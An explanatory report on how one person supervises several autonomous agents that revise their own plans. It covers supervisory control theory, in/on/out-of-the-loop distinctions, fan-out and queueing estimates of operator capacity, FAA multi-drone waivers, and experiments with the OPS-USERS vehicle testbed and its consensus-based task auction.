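# Human oversight of several autonomous agents that revise their own plans

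## What the supervisor does, and why replanning and broken links make it hard

One person can be responsible for several machines at once, such as a few survey drones, a fleet of driverless taxis, or a set of programs that write software. The machines do the work and choose, within limits, how to do it. The person sets the goals, checks on them occasionally, and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, and they call the person the supervisor.

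The agents often work from a shared plan, and many can rewrite it without approval when the weather changes, a battery runs low or a software test fails. They may do so while the supervisor is out of contact or busy with something else. This makes supervision harder, because a supervisor who approved one plan may be responsible half an hour later for another she has never seen.

### Supervisory control

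The term "supervisory control" comes from management. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compare the operator of an automated system with a boss. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. How closely the boss has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are.

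Supervisory control has a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It measures something, acts, measures the effect and corrects, while the human sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. In the broad sense, the computer may only translate, turning the operator's commands into detailed actions or raw data into a readable display. The practical difference is that in the strict case the computer can act on new information with what Sheridan and Hennessy call "only blanket authorization" from the supervisor. She may not know which case she is in, because she sees and acts through the computer in both. Machines that change their own plans belong to the strict case, and much of the trouble with them concerns what the blanket authorisation covered.

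The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result to plan better. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six functions, with the diagnosis of problems as a separate one. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments at very short intervals, intervenes and re-instructs at longer ones, and learns and plans at the longest. A person who can look only once every twenty minutes first loses the ability to monitor closely and make small adjustments, so either the machines make those adjustments or nobody does.

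Even with perfect contact, no supervisor of a complex system can follow every event in it, and she might not be able to absorb all the relevant facts even if she had them. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore want the system to give her only what a particular decision requires, in the clearest form available, to alert her to failures, and to suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results. They also conjecture that loss of control becomes more likely as the span of control widens, unless the subordinates exercise local control by interpreting global commands. This is a reason to let machines replan, separate from the limit on how many of them one person can keep working.

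### Agents and the plan they share

An agent is a robot, vehicle or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal that someone gave it. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster's definition covers only software that can generate a course of action at runtime without a complete model of the task, as programs built on large language models do. This report also includes vehicles whose planning software searches a model that engineers wrote beforehand. Their supervisor has the same problem, since the vehicles may end up following a course of action that did not exist when she gave her approval.

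Suppose three drones, A, B and C, have to photograph ten plots of farmland. Each plot takes about five minutes, including flight. Before take-off, the supervisor approves an assignment: A does plots 1 to 4, B does 5 to 7, and C does 8 to 10. The drones can communicate with one another throughout. The supervisor can communicate with them only through a relay aircraft that is in range for two minutes in every twenty, so she has contact from minute 0 to 2, from 20 to 22, and so on.

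The assignment is a shared plan. It allots tasks to agents, in some order or on some schedule, and each agent relies on it when it acts. For example, drone A skips plot 5 because the plan assigns that plot to drone B. Replanning means automatically replacing all or part of the current plan with a new one. If the drones could not communicate with one another, they might replan differently, and then two could fly to the same plot while another plot got no visit.

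Some changes matter more to the supervisor than others. The strategic plan sets which tasks the team will do, in this case the ten plots. The tactical plan sets which agent does each task and how, such as who flies to plot 6, by what route and in what order. Swapping plots between A and C is a tactical change, while dropping plot 4 is a strategic one, even if the drone's software handles both with the same code.

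Engineers also divide control by layers. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe the control of uncrewed aircraft as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in the air, the next navigates it, and the outermost manages the mission and its sensors or weapons. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so one person can control several aircraft only if the innermost loop is fully automated. This ordering shows what to automate first, but the distinction between strategic and tactical is more useful for deciding which mission changes a person should hear about.

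Plan limits are the bounds within which agents may replan without asking. The limits for the drones might let any drone take any plot, but require every drone to keep a fifth of its battery in reserve, stay on the farm and never drop a plot. Armies have long used something similar for people, called commander's intent. A commander states the required end state and the key tasks so that subordinates can carry on when the original plan fails or they lose contact with headquarters. An article from the Modern War Institute proposes giving uncrewed systems a version of this.

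An agent may be able to do things it has no authority to do. For example, a drone that can reach the neighbour's field may not have permission to photograph it. When nobody can list an agent's possible behaviours in advance, Foster recommends enforcing the important limits outside the agent, in a small trusted mechanism, such as a geographical fence in the flight controller, that blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent proposes. A rule such as "Do not drop a plot that the client cares about" is much harder to enforce this way.

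### Consent, veto and the loop

When a change falls outside the plan limits, a person has to be involved. Under a consent rule the agents act only after a human approves, while under a veto rule they act unless a human objects in time. Cummings and Mitchell use the older names, management by consent and management by exception, and place them at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. In the veto version of their simulator, a box appears on the screen up to 30 seconds before an aircraft arms or fires a weapon, and the aircraft goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

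Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". With a human in the loop, the robot can select a target and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The first two correspond roughly to a consent rule and a veto rule. Human Rights Watch adds that a weapon with a human nominally on the loop is in effect an out-of-the-loop weapon if the supervision is very limited, which matters a great deal for teams of agents.

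DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Department of Defense should drop these labels, partly because which label applies depends on which loop one means. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, and on it if the loop is holding speed and distance. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed wingmen, for which the pilot of a crewed aircraft is supposed to "call plays". If a wingman briefly leaves its mission to deal with a threat to the pilot, it is similarly unclear whether the pilot is still in the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, gives the same warning and adds the term "after the loop" for human review once an operation is over.

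The objection looks right for agents that replan. The drone supervisor is in the loop when she approves the assignment, on the loop for the two minutes after take-off, and out of the loop for the next eighteen. No single label describes her job, so asking about particular decisions is more informative.

### Two ways of being out of contact

Robots can lose their link to the supervisor because rock, hills, distance and deliberate jamming all disrupt radio signals. Designers often have to assume from the start that the link will be intermittent, meaning absent or delayed part of the time. According to C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* (2018), under the specifications for CODE, a drone-team programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, developers could count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander. That is about the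 speed of a 1990s telephone modem and enough to send an occasional snapshot.

With software agents, the connection usually works but the supervisor is not watching. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes coding agents that accept a task, work on it in an isolated environment and return the changes for review. The developer could check at any time while the agent works, but often does not. As Foster points out, the decisions behind a problem may be long past by the time anyone notices it, and perhaps nobody was watching when the agent made them.

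The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* reports that jamming routinely cuts the link between military drones and their operators. It adds that even when the link holds, engagements can happen too fast for operators to review them meaningfully.

The two situations call for different remedies because a developer who looks up can stop a program within seconds, whereas the drone supervisor can do nothing until the next relay contact. But both judge from old information on their screens. The staleness of that information is the time since it was last true. It reaches eighteen minutes for the drone supervisor just before each contact. For the developer, it is however long she has been away, and she may not know that anything has changed.

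### Minute seven

B finishes plot 5 at minute 5 and starts on plot 6. By minute 7 a headwind has drained its battery to the reserve, so B turns for home. A and C divide B's remaining plots. C will take plot 7 after its own three, and A will take plot 6 after its own four. The link returns at minute 20, just as C finishes plot 7 and A sets off for plot 6. The survey will end at minute 25 with all ten plots photographed.

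This is a good outcome, but the supervisor still has to establish what she approved, what the drones are now doing, and who decided it.

The supervisor's last accurate information is from minute 2, when all three drones were on their first plots. Many displays fill such a gap by moving each symbol along its planned route. At minute 19, such a display would show B at home with three plots finished. B is at home, but plot 6 is unfinished, so the correct position makes the display more misleading. A fault at a random moment in the cycle has a 90% chance of falling in a gap, in which case the supervisor learns of it nine minutes later on average, compared with thirteen minutes for B's fault.

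Her approval can be read in at least two ways. If she approved a list of ten plots, A and C have carried out her plan, but if she approved a list of who photographs what, they have replaced it. The decision to swap could be attributed to B, whose battery reading triggered it, to the engineer who chose the reserve, to the software on A and C that divided the work, or to the supervisor herself, if her plan limits allowed the swap.

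### Four questions

At minute 20, the supervisor needs to see more than three correct positions. She has two minutes to understand that the plan has changed, why it changed, and which parts she can still affect. Plot 7 is finished, but she could still give plot 6 to C.

Suppose every reassignment needed the supervisor's consent. C would finish its own plots at minute 15 and wait. If the supervisor answered a minute into the contact, A and C would each photograph one more plot, and the survey would end at minute 26, a minute late, with some of C's battery used up. If she missed the two-minute contact because her telephone rang, plots 6 and 7 would have to wait until minute 40. How much a consent rule hurts the survey depends mostly on whether somebody is there to answer. Requests can also go wrong while the link is up. Zhu and Cai note that approval prompts may come too often, be too technical,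 or arrive after the meaningful decision has been made.

A 30-second veto window would open and close around minute 7, when nobody could see it, so the drones would go ahead as if there were no veto. Keeping the window open until the next contact would give the supervisor a chance to object, but it would delay the drones about as long as asking for consent would.

Somebody has to decide before the link drops whether agents that lose contact should stop, go home, carry on with the last approved plan, or replan within limits. Permission can also outlast the circumstances in which a person gave it. If the farmer telephones at minute 10 to say that there are now people working in plot 7, C will fly there anyway. Software agents with standing permissions are in a similar position when a policy changes and they aren't told. Zhu and Cai want such permissions to come with conditions for renewal and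 a way to revoke them, though revocation works only if the message reaches the agent.

B's log might show that it gave up two plots, and the logs of A and C that they gained one each. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would also need the battery reading, the reserve setting and the name of whoever chose it, the messages between A and C, and the order of events, which may be unclear because the three separate clocks may not match. Foster warns that a bad result can come from a series of decisions that were each reasonable given what the agent knew, so a record of the final plan alone is not enough. The investigator would also need the exact wording of the supervisor's approval to tell whether A and C had the authority to take over B's plots or just happened to do something sensible.

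## How many agents one person can supervise

One person could probably have supervised more than the three drones in the farm survey. The limit depends mainly on how long each drone can work unattended and how much time the supervisor needs to deal with it when it can't. Researchers at Brigham Young University developed a formula from those two times in the early 2000s, and several later estimates start from it.

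### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, a supervisor can ignore an agent before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long, on average, the supervisor needs to bring it back to that level. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich illustrate neglect time with a robot that travels in the direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Denser obstacles shorten the neglect time, so a figure measured on one task may not hold for another.

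They then work out what share of the user's time one robot takes. In each cycle the robot runs for NT and needs attention for IT, so the share is IT/(NT + IT). Fan-out (FO), the number of agents that one person can keep working acceptably, is one divided by that share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a software agent runs for 28 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it uses a fifteenth of its supervisor's time, so she can manage fifteen such agents. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, get the same result by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time, the period an agent runs without help, and adding one. In this example, the supervisor can help fourteen other agents while the first runs for 28 minutes, and the added one is the first agent itself.

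This only works if the agents have identical times and never need the supervisor at the same moment, and if she moves between them without delay. The agents also have to be independent, which Crandall and colleagues define strictly to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The survey drones broke that condition when A and C took over B's plots. Agents that cover for one another may need the supervisor less often, but a bad shared plan can cause problems for several of them at once, so it isn't obvious whether one person can supervise more of them or fewer.

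For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the human to deal with all the others. This test is somewhat too strict. Suppose one robot can run unattended for only a minute and needs half a minute of help, while two others can run for ten minutes and need a minute each. The test rejects this team because the other two need two minutes between them, which is longer than the first robot can run unattended. But a supervisor who went back to the first robot after helping each of the others would never leave it for more than a minute.

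A designer can also raise fan-out without improving the system. Accepting worse work lengthens neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing the robot down does too, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Greater autonomy can also fail to save the supervisor time. They imagine a robot that reasons for itself for long periods but takes instructions only in formal logic, so writing the instructions uses up all the time saved.

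Neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT) are both hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing robots at random in a simulated world and timing them until they arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than in actual use, where users stepped in early because they saw dead ends coming or did not trust the robots. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divide activity time by interaction time to get fan-out, which equals NT/IT + 1 if the robot keeps working while its user instructs it, and NT/IT if it stands still. They also expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the user has to look over more of them and recall what each was doing. A fan-out calculated from tests of a single robot is therefore probably too high.

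### Adding the time agents spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that vehicles spend waiting for the supervisor:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time (WT) is the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the supervisor helps another vehicle, plus the time that passes because she hasn't noticed the problem. Once she turns to a vehicle, her thinking time counts as interaction time.

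Twelve people tested the simulator, each supervising four aircraft on a mission against air defences. Three people used each of its four versions. One version showed the schedule as a table, another showed it as a timeline, a third also recommended changes to it, and the last was the veto version with the 30-second box. Everyone did one session with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity in the busier session by between 36% and 67%. The drop was smallest, at 36%, for the veto version, which should have needed the operator least.

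Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35 seconds for queues. Typically, someone forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area. People who received schedule recommendations struggled most, because they kept trying to perfect the later schedule and lost track of the present. Only three people used each version, so that ranking could easily change in a repeat, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few.

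The formula is less convincing than the finding about unnoticed problems. It counts every minute an agent waits as a minute of the supervisor's time. That is reasonable if she has missed the problem, but if she is busy with another agent, the same minute is already counted in that agent's interaction time. Queueing time also depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to determine.

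### Requests in a queue

Queueing theory can be used to calculate how long agents wait for help, given the number of agents. If 12 agents each ask for help twice an hour and a request takes two minutes on average, the supervisor has 48 minutes of work per hour. Her utilisation, the share of time she is busy, is therefore 80%.

In the simplest queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, requests arrive at random, the time each one takes varies randomly around the average, and one person answers them in order. If ρ is utilisation and s is the average time per request, the average wait before she starts on a request is

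W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With 12 agents, the average wait is 2 × 0.8/0.2, or 8 minutes. With 14, she is busy 93% of the time and the average wait is 28 minutes. A fifteenth agent would keep her busy 100% of the time, and the queue would grow without limit. Fifteen is also the fan-out of an agent that runs for 28 minutes and needs 2 minutes of attention, so fan-out in this sense is the number of agents at which the supervisor has no spare time.

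The model overstates the wait when agents ask no further questions while waiting for an answer. In the model, requests arrive at the same rate however many agents are waiting, but a drone that hovers until somebody answers will usually not send a second question. The right-hand columns below use a variant in which each agent runs for an average of 28 minutes after an answer, then stops until it gets the next one.

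| Agents | Busy, M/M/1 | Average wait, M/M/1 | Busy, agents stop and wait | Average wait, agents stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 1.3 min | 39% | 0.9 min |
| 10 | 67% | 4 min | 62% | 2.1 min |
| 12 | 80% | 8 min | 73% | 3.1 min |
| 14 | 93% | 28 min | 81% | 4.4 min |

The difference at 14 agents is large, but part of it comes from agents doing less work. On average, 2.6 of the 14 are stopped while waiting for or getting help, and stopped agents generate no new requests.

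Both versions understate the wait when many agents ask for help together. If a failed server stops all 12 agents at once, the average wait is 11 minutes and the last agent waits 22, even if the supervisor has nothing else to do. This can happen when robotaxis in one city meet the same disruption.

### The 70% threshold

According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the example should have ten agents rather than fifteen. Similarly, in older queueing work on air traffic controllers, delays rose quickly as the time controllers were busy went from 65% to 75%.

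Seventy per cent is better used as a warning level than as a precise limit, because the queueing formula has no threshold there. With two-minute requests, the average wait rises from 3.7 minutes at 65% to 6 minutes at 75%, and it rises faster still above that.

Low utilisation does not prove safety either. The simulator counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was inactive, so anyone who measured only how busy operators were would mistake the most harmful kind of waiting for spare capacity. The experiments in the next section measured utilisation while software prompted people to replan.

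### A model built from recorded behaviour

Averages leave out which vehicle a person chooses to help, and when. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, use logs of what people and vehicles did instead. Their model has four parts:

- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator is helping it
- how its state changes while she is not
- how long she takes before turning to another vehicle
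- which vehicle she chooses

The simulation distinguishes 22 states, such as "waiting outside for a destination". It draws a delay from the logs, picks a vehicle, and replays a recorded interaction followed by a recorded period of neglect. It then repeats these steps. It favours recordings from a similar moment in the mission, since people behave differently as time runs out.

Sixty-four people directed simulated vehicles that fetched objects from a building. After eight minutes, the building "blew up" with any vehicles still inside. Everyone played with two, four, six and eight vehicles. Each pick-up included a map-search task. One group of sixteen had no help. A second group had software that suggested where to look on the map and was right about 70–75% of the time. In the third group, idle vehicles chose their own destinations and set off after 15 seconds unless the person overruled them.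 The fourth group had both aids.

Teams collected more objects as they grew to six vehicles, with no clear difference between six and eight, but larger teams also lost more vehicles. The best team size therefore depends partly on how serious it is to lose a vehicle, which neither neglect time nor interaction time measures.

To test the model's predictions, Crandall and colleagues built it using only data from the unaided group and edited the recordings to imitate each aid. To imitate self-directing vehicles, for instance, they cut idle stretches off at 15 seconds and inserted the behaviour of a vehicle that had just received a destination. They then compared the predictions with what the other three groups actually did.

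The predictions for the search aid fell within the 95% confidence intervals at every team size. For the self-directing vehicles, the model correctly predicted the number of objects collected. It also predicted that self-direction would reduce vehicle losses, but people supervising the smallest teams, of two vehicles, lost more. That increase was not statistically significant, and Crandall and colleagues suggest excessive trust in the vehicles only as a possible explanation. With both aids, the only prediction outside its interval was the number of objects collected by four-vehicle teams.

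This is a fairly good result for systems not used to build the model, although groups of sixteen give wide intervals and the researchers had scaled the predictions to correct known errors in the base model. The error in predicting losses is more worrying than its size suggests, because it involved a veto rule, and a designer would want to predict whether people use their veto. The model also keeps two of the old assumptions, that vehicles do independent tasks and that the operator deals with one at a time.

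### Ratios that regulators allow

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits a pilot to one small drone at a time under its Part 107 rules, unless it grants a waiver. For example, an FAA *Certificate of Waiver* issued to the company Enhanced Patrol allows one remote pilot to operate several drones at once, beyond visual line of sight. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the FAA reviews each police or fire service system separately and typically allows up to about four drones per pilot.

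The Las Vegas police received such an approval in September 2025. Skydio's *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver*, a summary by the drones' manufacturer, gives the limit as four drones per pilot, within three miles and mostly below 200 feet. HeraldNet's *Increasing use of drones by police will need rules*, a newspaper opinion piece, gives the same ratio and cites a police official. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article, says that the New York Power Authority received an approval in January 2026 and twelve more public safety agencies did in March, under a streamlined process.

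By the basic formula, one pilot can supervise four drones only if each runs alone for at least three times as long as it needs help. Keeping the pilot below 70% utilisation raises that to nearly five times as long. This seems plausible for the work Skydio describes, such as pre-programmed inspections or a fresh drone relieving one with a low battery. The drones plan their own routes and return automatically if they lose the connection. The pilot can also pause the whole fleet or send it home with one click, so four problems at once may need only one interaction, which the models above don't account for.

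But these descriptions come from a vendor and include no measured neglect or interaction times. DroneXL (2026) calls pilot workload the central regulatory question and notes that the announcement omitted the conditions of each waiver. Without those conditions, outsiders can't easily judge whether four is cautious or generous.

Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports that the security company Sunflower Labs has permission for one pilot to supervise six drones in the air, so four is not the limit either. The article adds that one pilot can therefore support at least 18 installed systems, since each drone can fly up to eight hours a day. This works if the flights are spread evenly through the day. If alarms trigger them at random and each drone flies the full eight hours, more than six of the 18 will be needed at once about 39% of the time.

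Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) describes a NASA-sponsored working group whose central question is how few operators, m, can safely oversee N aircraft without having too much or too little to do. One subgroup uses simulation to estimate when humans have to intervene, and another is developing measures of workload and safety.

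If two supervisors share 24 of the agents from the queueing example, each is still 80% busy, but the average wait falls from 8 minutes to about 3.6 because whoever is free takes the next request. This assumes that either supervisor can take over any agent without first working out what it was doing. The working group treats handovers between operators as a source of extra workload, so the real gain would be smaller.

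The US Air Force has not settled on a ratio for its uncrewed wingmen. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter. He also reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, warned on a conference panel in December 2026 that operators in general already face an overwhelming cognitive load and that connecting all the data could make it worse. Cropsey gave no measurements. Ratios are likely to be lower in a cockpit than in a control room because the pilot also has an aircraft to fly. If flying takes half her attention, her fan-out for the wingmen falls by half.

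## Simulated vehicle teams whose plans a person approves

Fan-out formulas assume that each vehicle works independently. In OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs, or uncrewed vehicles of any kind, Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), a testbed from MIT and the company Aurora Flight Sciences, four vehicles share a plan and divide the work among themselves, while one person approves the list of tasks. Around 2010, researchers used the testbed to study how often software should offer a supervisor a new plan and whether the supervisor's changes to such plans help.

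*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a team of a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and a drone that carries missiles. The vehicles look for moving targets on a map, track any that are hostile or unidentified, and destroy the hostile ones. The experiments used simulated vehicles, though people have also used the same displays to control small real vehicles.

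The supervisor sets the strategic plan, and the vehicles work out the tactical plan among themselves. They can swap tasks without her approval as long as the overall plan gets no worse, and they choose when to refuel. The supervisor must approve every new task list and every missile launch. She also looks at each target the team finds, then labels it hostile, unknown or friendly. Cummings and colleagues call this arrangement a human on the loop, but under Human Rights Watch's definitions, requiring her approval for missile launches makes her a human in the loop.

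The supervisor can most easily help with the search for undiscovered targets. The software divides the map into cells and estimates the probability that each contains one. If a vehicle scans a fraction f of a cell and finds nothing, the software multiplies that probability by 1 − f, so scanning 80% of a cell cuts a 10% chance to 2%. Because targets move, the software then spreads the probabilities into neighbouring cells. A vehicle with time to spare takes the path most likely to reveal a target, but it looks only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. It may therefore keep searching nearby while a remote corner of the map goes unsearched. The supervisor can correct this by adding a search task there.

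### An auction without an auctioneer

Once the supervisor has approved a task list, the vehicles divide it up with the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced CBBA, an auction that alternates between two phases and in which every vehicle keeps its own record of which vehicles are winning.

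1. **Bundle building.** Each vehicle works out how much each task would add to the score of its own plan. It picks the task that adds most, recalculates the rest on the assumption that it will do that one, picks again, and so on. The resulting list is its bundle. Its bid for a task is the amount the task added at the moment it joined the bundle.
2. **Conflict resolution.** Vehicles send their neighbours the highest bids they know of and the names of the bidders. A vehicle that finds a higher bid than its own drops the task. It also drops every task it picked afterwards, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would be doing the one it has just lost.

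The phases repeat until no bundle changes.

Suppose the list has three search areas, north, east and south, and no vehicle may take more than two. The boat can reach only the east. The helicopter and the plane can reach all three. These are the bids, in points:

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter, round 1 | 12 | – | 7 |
| Plane, round 1 | 10 | 6 | – |
| Boat, round 1 | – | 7 | – |
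| Plane, round 2 | – | 8 | – |

In the first round, the plane picks the north and then the east. It bids only 6 for the east because it would arrive there late, after searching the north. When the vehicles compare bids, the plane loses the north to the helicopter and the east to the boat, so it starts again with an empty bundle. It can now fly straight to the east, so the value of that task rises to 8, which beats the boat's bid of 7. In the next exchange the boat drops the east, and nothing changes after that. The helicopter has the north and south, the plane has the east, and the boat has no task from the list. If the plane's bid had stayed at 6, the boat would have kept a task the plane could do better.

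In OPS-USERS, the software could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second. The vehicles need to know only one another's bids, not the positions or routes those bids are based on. This keeps messages short, but a log of the auction would show that the helicopter won the north by 12 to 10 but not why.

The algorithm is guaranteed to end without two vehicles holding the same task only if the network is strongly connected, meaning that a message from any vehicle can reach every other one, directly or through other vehicles. If the boat can communicate only with the helicopter, and the helicopter with the plane, the auction still works but needs more exchanges. If the plane loses contact with both before the first exchange, it keeps the tasks of searching the north and the east. The helicopter then also searches the north and the boat also searches the east, even though every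 vehicle has followed its rules correctly. The experiments in this section left the links intact, and the next section covers what happened when researchers broke them.

The supervisor does not bid in this auction, so she can change which tasks are on the list but not which vehicle wins each one. Guillet, Grand and Lesire have since extended CBBA so that one participant can bid on behalf of another. With this extension, a team can be anything from fully decentralised to one in which a human assigns every task, and the vehicles still reach agreement in the same way. They tested it with simulated robots.

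### What the supervisor sees and approves

Most of the time, the supervisor looks at a map display with symbols for the vehicles, targets and search tasks. The display also has a timeline of events, a chat window where a simulated command centre sends intelligence and orders, and a graph comparing the plan's expected and actual performance.

The ground station runs its own copy of the planner. When it finds a plan whose predicted score is at least 10% higher than the current plan's, a button marked "replan" turns green and flashes. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a master's thesis on the same testbed, gives the threshold as 5%, so it may have differed between versions. The supervisor can press the button at any time.

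Pressing it opens the schedule comparison display, which shows three shapes side by side:

- the current schedule, in grey
- the schedule that the software proposes, in green
- a working schedule, in blue, which starts as a copy of the proposal

The top half of each shape is a grid that fills up according to how much area the vehicles would search. The bottom half shows what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do. A fuller shape means a better plan, so she can quickly compare the three without reading numbers.

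If the proposal leaves out a task she wants, she can ask a "what if" question by dragging that task into a triangle in the middle of the screen. The software then tries to build a schedule that includes it, and the blue shape changes to show the result. If there isn't enough time or fuel, or if only a more important task could be added, the task pops back out of the triangle. She can repeat this as often as she likes before she accepts the blue or green schedule, or cancels and keeps the grey one.

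Clare scores this division of labour on a scale from 2 (human alone) to −2 (computer alone). He gives deciding when to replan a 2, drafting the plan a −1, and choosing the final plan a 1. The supervisor has most of the authority over plans that the software largely writes.

The display also deliberately leaves out which vehicle will do which task, to save her effort. The ground station sends the vehicles only a list of tasks with priorities, and they hold their own auction, so they may divide the work differently from the way the ground station did when it drew the shapes. Her approval therefore covers the list, which settles one of the ambiguities in the farm survey. If the helicopter later takes over a search from the plane, the change is still within what she approved.

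The shapes also show little about why one plan scores higher than another. Clare reports that the planner frustrated about 35% of participants in the first experiment. One wrote that "the algorithm does its own thing most of the time". The planner scores plans with a formula its designers fixed in advance. A supervisor with other priorities can change the task list but not the formula.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

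In the first experiment, 31 people trained for about half an hour and then supervised the team in three ten-minute sessions. The button lit up every 30 seconds in one session, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third, give or take a few seconds. The sessions had about 20, 13 and 5 prompts respectively. The software could usually find a slightly better plan about every ten seconds, but the researchers held these plans back until the next prompt was due. The experiment therefore tested how often to interrupt someone, not whether a 10% improvement is the right reason to do so.

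Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and ultimately worsen the whole system's performance. Their two-page *Erratum* (2010), in the journal's next issue, is also worth consulting for the exact figures.

The instructions told all participants to evaluate the software's plans when the button lit up, but a statistical clustering of the recorded actions showed that only nine had done so. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The nine performed better and had less work to do.

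People who answered every prompt were less busy than people who ignored them. Those who ignored the prompts could still replan whenever they liked, and some did so rapidly, which added to their work and kept the vehicles from operating at full capacity.

This does not show that following prompts makes people better supervisors. Participants with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software, but they may also have been quicker at everything else. Those who performed poorly also tended to have a negative view of drones in general. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to assign people at random to follow the prompts or not, which would probably be difficult, since only a third of them complied with an instruction.

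None of the nine had military experience, and Cummings and colleagues say that the participants with such experience had negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles. The designers meant the system for a soldier using a laptop in the field, so the people who used it as intended were probably the least like its eventual users.

### Nine collaborators and one obedient operator

Cummings and colleagues next examined what the nine people, whom they now called collaborators, had contributed, by comparing them with one person who played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 trials, nine at each prompt interval. The obedient operator opened the comparison display at every prompt, accepted whatever the software proposed, usually within half a second, and never added a search task. The collaborators changed about 30% of the proposed plans, generally only slightly and with the help of "what if" questions.

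| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | more than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% |
| Area searched | up to 30% better at 30 and 45 seconds, no clear difference at 120 |
| Time on track | no measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | no difference |

The gain in targets found is large, and it is more informative than the gain in area searched because at 120 seconds the collaborators found more targets without searching noticeably more ground. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to judgement about where to look, when to return to an area, and when to abandon a plan that wasn't working. A planner that looks four waypoints ahead is obviously weak at all three.

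The obedient operator's search coverage improved as the prompts became rarer. Cummings and colleagues think the consent rule was probably responsible. The vehicles could not receive new tracking and attack tasks until the next replan, so they searched in the meantime. If a supervisor replans exactly every 120 seconds, a task that comes up at a random moment waits 60 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds if she replans every 30. In this mission, the delay helped the search, possibly at the expense of other goals.

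People did not measurably improve performance on the tasks that followed fixed rules. The software already kept track of known targets between 79% and 99% of the time, and once someone had labelled a target hostile, the armed drone followed it until an order to fire arrived, so a person could improve little. But the number of hostile targets destroyed is a poor measure of how well the supervisor's approval serves its purpose, because she approves launches mainly to keep the drone from firing at the wrong target. The comparison does not include how often anyone misidentified a target.

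The collaborators were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance tends to suffer, but this figure leaves out the time they spent watching the screen. It did not differ significantly between the three intervals. With only nine people, that is weak evidence that the prompt rate did not affect their workload, especially since the first analysis, which covered everyone, found that rapid replanning could raise it.

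The 50% figure should be read with care because it is the largest of several gaps and comes from a selected group. Grouping people by how they responded to prompts is reasonable, but the researchers did so after seeing the data, and one of their stated reasons for leaving out the other 22 was that the nine performed better. The figure therefore compares the best third of the participants with the unaided planner. Cummings and colleagues don't report how all 31 did against the obedient operator, which someone deciding whether to put a person in this role would want to know. They note that operators who refuse to work with the software can make the whole system perform worse, so some of the 22 may have done no better than a person who approved everything.

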